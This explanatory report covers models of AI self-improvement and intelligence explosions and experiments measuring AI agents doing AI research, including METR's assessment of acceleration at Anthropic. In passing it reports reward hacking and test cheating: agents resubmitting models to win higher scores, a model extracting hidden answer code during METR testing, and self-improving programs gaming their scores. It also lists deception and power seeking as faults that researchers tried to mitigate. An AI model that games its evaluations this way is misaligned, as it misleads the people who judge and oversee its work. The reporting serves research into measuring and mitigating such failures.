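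| Thinking multiplied by | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | no gain |
| 100 | 50.5 times | 10 times | 2.0 times | no gain |
| 1,000 | 500.5 times | 32 times | 2.0 times | no gain |

(The columns are the ordinary average of the two inputs, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean, and whichever input is smaller.)

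In the basic model, a loop with *r* = 2 explodes. If the elasticity is 1, however, each doubling of efficiency raises research output by only 1.41 times. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, so it takes just as long as the last and growth is only exponential. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output can never more than double. Once it nears that ceiling, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and the loop fades. A higher *r* would slow the fading but could not prevent it, because each doubling would still need more research than the last while research output stayed capped.

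Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a training method needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many tests, so the number of experiments grows along with the amount of thinking. Researchers can also learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large supply of careful AI researchers could also find bugs before a test started, choose more informative tests and stop them as soon as the result was clear.

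How much efficiency gains help research depends on how large the experiments need to be. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, researchers could run far more GPT-3-sized experiments, but few of them would be useful if the open questions concerned models a thousand times larger. If a useful test always takes a fixed share of the company's chips, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of tests the company can run.

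Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. In this case, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but any quality above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation of the 2025 finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips each year, and they might have found other kinds without that expectation.

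Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. They and their co-authors on the 2026 paper call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

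A company that is short of chips can also buy more. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that if these economic loops are strong enough, AI progress can accelerate even without better algorithms. But they expect such loops to be slower, and power, capital and politics could all limit them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

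### Generation time

The basic equation also assumes, for simplicity, that every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement helps only after someone has built it into a system and put that system to work. In his August 2026 paper for Forethought, Ord examines what happens when the loop runs in separate rounds. He compares it to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to return to the microphone. Steps that short make little difference, but a round of AI development can take months.

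If a system starts with an ability of 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its ability, with gains compounding continuously, its ability reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, its ability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the system's ability stays finite because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, and each adds a finite amount.

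A curve can therefore reach infinity in a limited time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so generation time must approach zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. The total is finite when each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord proves that if the rounds shorten fast enough, even adding 1 to ability each round is enough to reach infinity. If they don't, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however quickly the gains per round grow.

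Eth and Davidson considered how generation time might fall. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Repeating this would bring training time towards zero, but Ord thinks training time would reach a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, while designing a better pretraining process takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects their gains to run out if everything else stays the same. This would probably happen to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model is frozen.

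Ord finds the following course plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling and growth slows.

Growth in the third stage could still be dramatic. If each round took a week and improved ability by 5%, ability would rise more than twelvefold in a year. Ord's correction rules out ability reaching infinity in a finite time, but it still allows a period of acceleration whose length depends on how far generation time can fall.

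It also makes forecasting harder. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the simplest models, such accelerating growth leads to infinity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and still finite at every later date. According to Ord, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. He suggests that leading AI companies report their generation times.

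### Calibrations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity. They test instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. This is closer to what most people mean by an explosion and more useful to test for.

Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links:

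- *From research effort to better algorithms.* This is *r*. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power have all roughly tripled each year.
- *From better algorithms to more capable AI.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Each extra point takes about 15% more efficiency.
- *From more capable AI to more research effort.* They have almost no direct evidence for this link, so they work out how strong it would need to be.

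The loop sustains itself only if each extra point increases research enough to produce at least one more. Gaining a point requires about 15% more efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort when *r* is 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume the older model did not speed up engineers at all. For recent Claude models, they use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, though they think it is very likely too high. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that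 it has been getting stronger and may soon cross the threshold.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the paper lists several besides the one it uses. The next table shows the threshold for each of them if everything else stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Extra research needed per point |
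|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, the figure used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all improvements) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all improvements, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9% a point would be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

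The 9% is also an average over more than a year of releases, so the recent return could be higher. Suppose the first 12 points doubled researchers' speed and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but the return on the last four points would average about 17%, above the threshold.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while on Cunningham and colleagues' figures it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. A disagreement about how much AI speeds up research would be enough to explain the gap. If AI had made Anthropic's research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, instead of four times, the same calculation would give a return of about 2% to 3% a point and a shortfall of five to ten times. Better measurements of the speed-up would therefore do more to settle the matter than more elaborate equations.

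The feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up the whole research programme. Engineers who write code four times as fast do not make discoveries four times as fast if they then have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

### Self-improvement with losses

In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff. He accepts much of the evidence cited by believers in an explosion, including that coding assistants are abruptly changing research and engineering jobs and have brought formidable problems in training larger models within reach. But few labs have both the best models and the resources to build the next ones. He expects friction to limit self-improvement, and compares this limit to Amdahl's law.

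Amdahl's law is the rule in computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on writing code and running tests, and 20% on choosing questions and judging results. Making the first part ten times faster cuts the total time to 28% of what it was, so the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, the project would go only five times as fast. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

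Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result from a model with two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the compute, perfecting that one at most doubles overall efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the part it is good at, then stalls until AI can help with the rest. Before it stalls, a growth spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

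Lambert's analogy depends on whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck", as a reader of Interconnects asked. Amdahl's law doesn't settle this, because the limit it sets depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If people must always do 20% of the work, the speed-up can never exceed five times. If AI learns to do half of that 20%, the limit rises to ten times, and it keeps rising as AI learns more. Sceptics therefore need to explain why some part of research will stay hard to automate, and believers need to explain why each obstacle will be overcome before the gains from overcoming the last one run out.

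A feedback loop can speed up progress a lot even if each gain is smaller than the last. By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, an extra point of capability brings in about 9% more research, but the next point needs 15% more, so each gain produces another about 0.6 times as large. One point leads to another 0.6, then 0.36, then about 0.22, and the total approaches 2.5. As long as companies keep adding people and chips at the old rate, progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. If each gain produced another 0.9 times as large, progress would be ten times as fast. In both cases progress would settle at the faster rate rather than keep accelerating, so neither is an explosion. But a small strengthening of the loop matters much more when it is already close to the threshold, and measurement errors matter more there too.

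### What the models leave out

All these models reduce AI to one or two numbers, and the shape of a growth curve can depend on what people choose those numbers to measure. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard player rating. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and on the underlying scale the same programs have improved exponentially. Other measures can reach infinity without a remarkable change in ability. If a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100% on those tasks, and it may still be unable to learn a new job.

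A single number also combines skill at AI research with skill at other things. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two in one version of their model. The loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could rapidly get better at those while its broader abilities and its effect on the economy grew much more slowly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term because code and mathematics are easy to check. It could later spread to broader abilities, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

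The largest omission is the evaluator. The basic equation turns effort into improvement at a rate set by *r*, which assumes that improvements are easy to recognise. The self-improving programs described above relied on a score to recognise them, and some learned to cheat. With a bad score, the loop can fade even when the model predicts acceleration. At an *r* of 1.4, Epoch's estimate for image recognition, each doubling needs about 1.64 times as much work as the last, but the workforce doubles, so progress accelerates. If part of every measured gain came from exploiting the test, a measured doubling might make AI only 1.6 times as good at research. The work needed would then grow slightly faster than the real workforce, and the loop would fade even though every benchmark showed the predicted gains.

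Human judgment can also set the minimum generation time. If people take a week to decide whether each new system is better, no round can take less than a week, however quickly AI produces the candidates. Automating the decision would remove that delay, but any error in the automated score would carry over into later systems. Cunningham and colleagues list research taste, the ability to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing, among the things they have yet to model.

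The equations would be the same whether the AI had an open-ended goal of its own or simply carried out the next job a company gave it. But they assume that someone or something keeps directing all the additional research at improving AI, and can still tell better systems from worse ones once they are too capable for the tests to measure.

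## Controlled tests of AI agents doing AI research

Experiments can show how much an AI agent's success at research depends on being able to tell better results from worse ones, because researchers can choose whether to give the agent a score. In some experiments, the agent tries to raise a score that researchers have defined. In others, it gets an open question and has to judge which ideas deserve more work and whether it has found anything worth reporting. In 2026, agents outperformed people on several scored tasks but generally did badly without a score.

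### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same programming test. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

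That comparison shows how long a person takes to reach a fourfold speedup, but not how far a person could get in a month. The result also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. METR also tested agents on a program that people had already tuned thoroughly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. They have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models tried to improve on the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and Mythos Preview might have done better. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% had taken the volunteers about 16 hours, so Opus 4.8 did the equivalent of roughly three working days.

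Anthropic has also had agents research whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

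### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers extended this approach to ten known faults in AI models, asking whether agents could invent training methods that reduce each one (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

| Failure | What the faulty model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
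| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has the information to know is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
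| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. The method was then used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

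The score was the geometric mean of a method's progress on each benchmark, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is a perfect result. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. This discourages an agent from improving one benchmark result and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

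The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had not been told about, and the gains held up in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

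However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt each and never saw their results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of those.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If all 150 were equally good, with a true score of 20, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 28. The people submitted only about four ideas per failure, so chance would have raised their best score much less. The experiment shows that agents can search through many more methods than people can, but not that an agent has better ideas than an experienced researcher.

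Once people had defined the score, human ideas also did little to help the agents. In 30 further runs, agents that started from one of the researchers' ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. The monitor might have missed more determined cheating.

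Another experiment resembles one step in a self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions could differ more in other ways.

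### METR's time horizon

A result such as "52 times as fast" is hard to compare with a result on another task. METR's *time horizon* puts many tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. METR times people on the tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

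METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a human work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year about 20 months later.

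METR's estimates are unreliable at the top of the scale because it can only locate a model's limit with tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the earlier collection. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks, though their lengths are partly estimates. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

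Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

Even an accurate time horizon would not measure how much faster research goes. People still have to write instructions, wait for the agent and check its work, and they may want more than a program that passes its tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them.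 The gap he describes is large. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on only 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to test agents on research that can't be graded automatically. They point out that the most impressive results so far come from tasks with a fixed measure of success. For example, the company Prime Intellect reported that its large automated search beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. Some teams have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree, and a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances.

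Their alternative is a *shadow evaluation*, which works as follows:

1. The researchers find a strong paper that its authors have not yet made public, so an agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from training.
2. The authors write down the paper's main research question without hinting at promising approaches.
3. An agent gets six days to answer the question and write a paper of its own. It has $3,000 of credit for running AI models, further credit for experiments, a computer and access to the web.
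4. The original authors grade the result as they would a conference submission.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work on both, using general-purpose scaffolding. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject"), and the detection paper scored 1 ("strong reject").

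The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug and a one-day extension. Before the tests, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

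The agents went wrong mostly in what they did next. The agent working on the personality question had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, got some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining hundred or so hours. Instead, it argued that no detector of this kind could work. One of the original authors called that inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

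The agents also left most of their money unspent. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected it again.

That reviewer had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. When the AI reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

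Anthropic's automated alignment researchers sometimes searched narrowly, but this did little harm. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on two other failures they switched techniques once another one scored better. Agents can use scores to see when their current approach has stopped working and a different one is worth trying. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge this from the evidence and the reviews, and they did it badly.

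Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding. The agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly. The agent found a more realistic dataset than its predecessor had, but again made no novel contribution. The mistakes were therefore not limited to one model, though they may be easier to fix than they look. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news article, reports the view that firmer constraints in the scaffolding would solve some of the problems.

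Two papers are a very small sample, and they could be unusually hard for an agent. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had spent months on their papers, so a person with only six days might also have failed. Each agent had to produce a paper and could not choose to report that it had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released the reviews and most of the agents' work so that others can check their judgement.

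### Newer models and other tests of judgement

The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but had apparently published no results by late November 2026. The closest available evidence is METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

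A test in political economy gave a more mixed result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research questions and study designs with those in a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a rival analysis, which claims that AI's ability to judge experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and already exceeds a human expert baseline.

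A test by Anthropic suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session, although deciding to abandon a whole project is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, was about to take an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

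### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI will become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics. In an essay quoted by Noahpinion, he writes that a 2023 model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. He argues that models overtake the best people within a few years in any field where a computer can check their answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice.

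Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to define a measure that agents cannot game, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He adds that a real advance improves results on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed to improve translation and proved useful for almost everything else.

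The work on automated alignment researchers supports this last point. The agents' methods generalised when they were developed against several benchmarks, but not when they were developed against only one. But people had to choose and validate the benchmarks, which is the work Wu had in mind.

The comparison with mathematics depends on how easily someone can check a result. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, even when the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If so, the computer could check the longer version as reliably as the shorter one, and people would only have to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem.

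Some AI research comes close to this, such as AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. Five alignment agents working for 48 hours could test about 150 methods, or roughly one per agent every hour and a half. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each check took three days, the same five agents would need 90 days for 150 checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment could therefore progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Patel's first measure can also be slow at full scale, because it requires training a model before testing how well it predicts new text.

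For other results, the check itself may be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success. An automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving its developers confident in an unsafe system. Grading the shadow evaluations was also slow, because it took days of work by experts on each question.

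The analogy therefore holds well for speeding up code and running small training experiments, but much less well for research where people must decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work on leading AI systems is this open-ended. Patel offers some evidence that it is a small part. He and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from better filtering and from text generated by AI. An agent can test a filter by training a small model on the text that remains. Anthropic likewise argues that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, although it thinks people are still better at recognising dead ends and deciding which results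 to trust.

An AI reviewer that could recognise good research would make the distinction less important, because developers could train agents using its verdicts as a score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

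## Measurements inside AI companies

In the shadow evaluations, an agent worked alone on a research question for six days. In an AI company, agents work alongside researchers who choose the questions, notice dead ends and take over when an agent fails. An agent that does badly alone can still speed up the company's research, so a more direct test is whether the company's models now improve faster than before. Only the companies have the data for that test, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the results the companies report.

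### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how the company's algorithms had improved, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

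METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It also reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

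Research gets harder and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR thought that a company could speed up markedly only by greatly increasing some other input. But after seeing the data, most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, although they still disagreed about the evidence.

### The slope before and after October 2025

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the slope of METR's later trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change.

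Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because METR added data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026.

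In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, without the unreleased models, the scores also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress at the old pace. A single jump can look like a faster trend. If an index rises by 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 6, the year's total is 21 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, even though the underlying pace has not changed. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old trend, and the later but smaller Opus 4.7 only about one point above it.

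dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways to test this idea. A jump alone did not fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. On that reading Anthropic has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure. The difference matters for forecasts, because a jump adds its points once while a steeper slope adds more every year.

The estimate also depends on other reasonable choices, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This kind of index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it, so adding other companies' models can change Anthropic's scores too. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers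 may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the tests look easier than they are and understate Anthropic's recent progress.

The index is also running short of hard tests. Leading models now get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, and a benchmark that every new model passes can no longer show which is better. abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that Anthropic calculated the score for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. With fewer tests, an unusually good or bad result on one moves the score more.

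All these benchmarks have answers that a computer or a language model can grade. People wrote the tasks and decided what would count as success. The index therefore measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving at reaching goals that somebody else specified, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. METR also says the index could underestimate the acceleration, because some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

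### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. The most obvious is computing power, because a model trained with more of it generally scores higher. Anthropic was using more every year, but that alone would not make the line steeper. If a company triples its training compute every year and each tripling adds 15 points to the index, the index rises by 15 points every year. To double the slope through computing power alone, the company would have to start multiplying its compute by nine each year. METR had the figures for training compute in each area of the work and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

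The remaining possible causes are AI assistance, a larger or better staff, and new training methods that people would have found without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

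The 80% refers only to the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. If the rate went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the rate would have risen to only 1.2 without AI's added contribution, so Anthropic is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. The full effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, since employees were already using Claude in the earlier period.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposes a simpler cause for the faster progress of Anthropic's models. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because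 the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. As far as the sparse data show, Anthropic's rate was steady before and after the change, as OpenAI's had been.

This is a serious alternative to METR's guess, and METR accepts part of it. Both accounts can be right about late 2025, but they differ about October 2026. If other causes produced much of the original acceleration and AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then either total acceleration has grown or the other causes have faded. Fading is quite possible, because the easy gains from a new training method run out. Future models would help separate the two explanations. A single delayed benefit should leave a steady slope that eventually flattens, whereas help from AI should make the slope steeper as the assistants improve, unless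 something else holds the research back.

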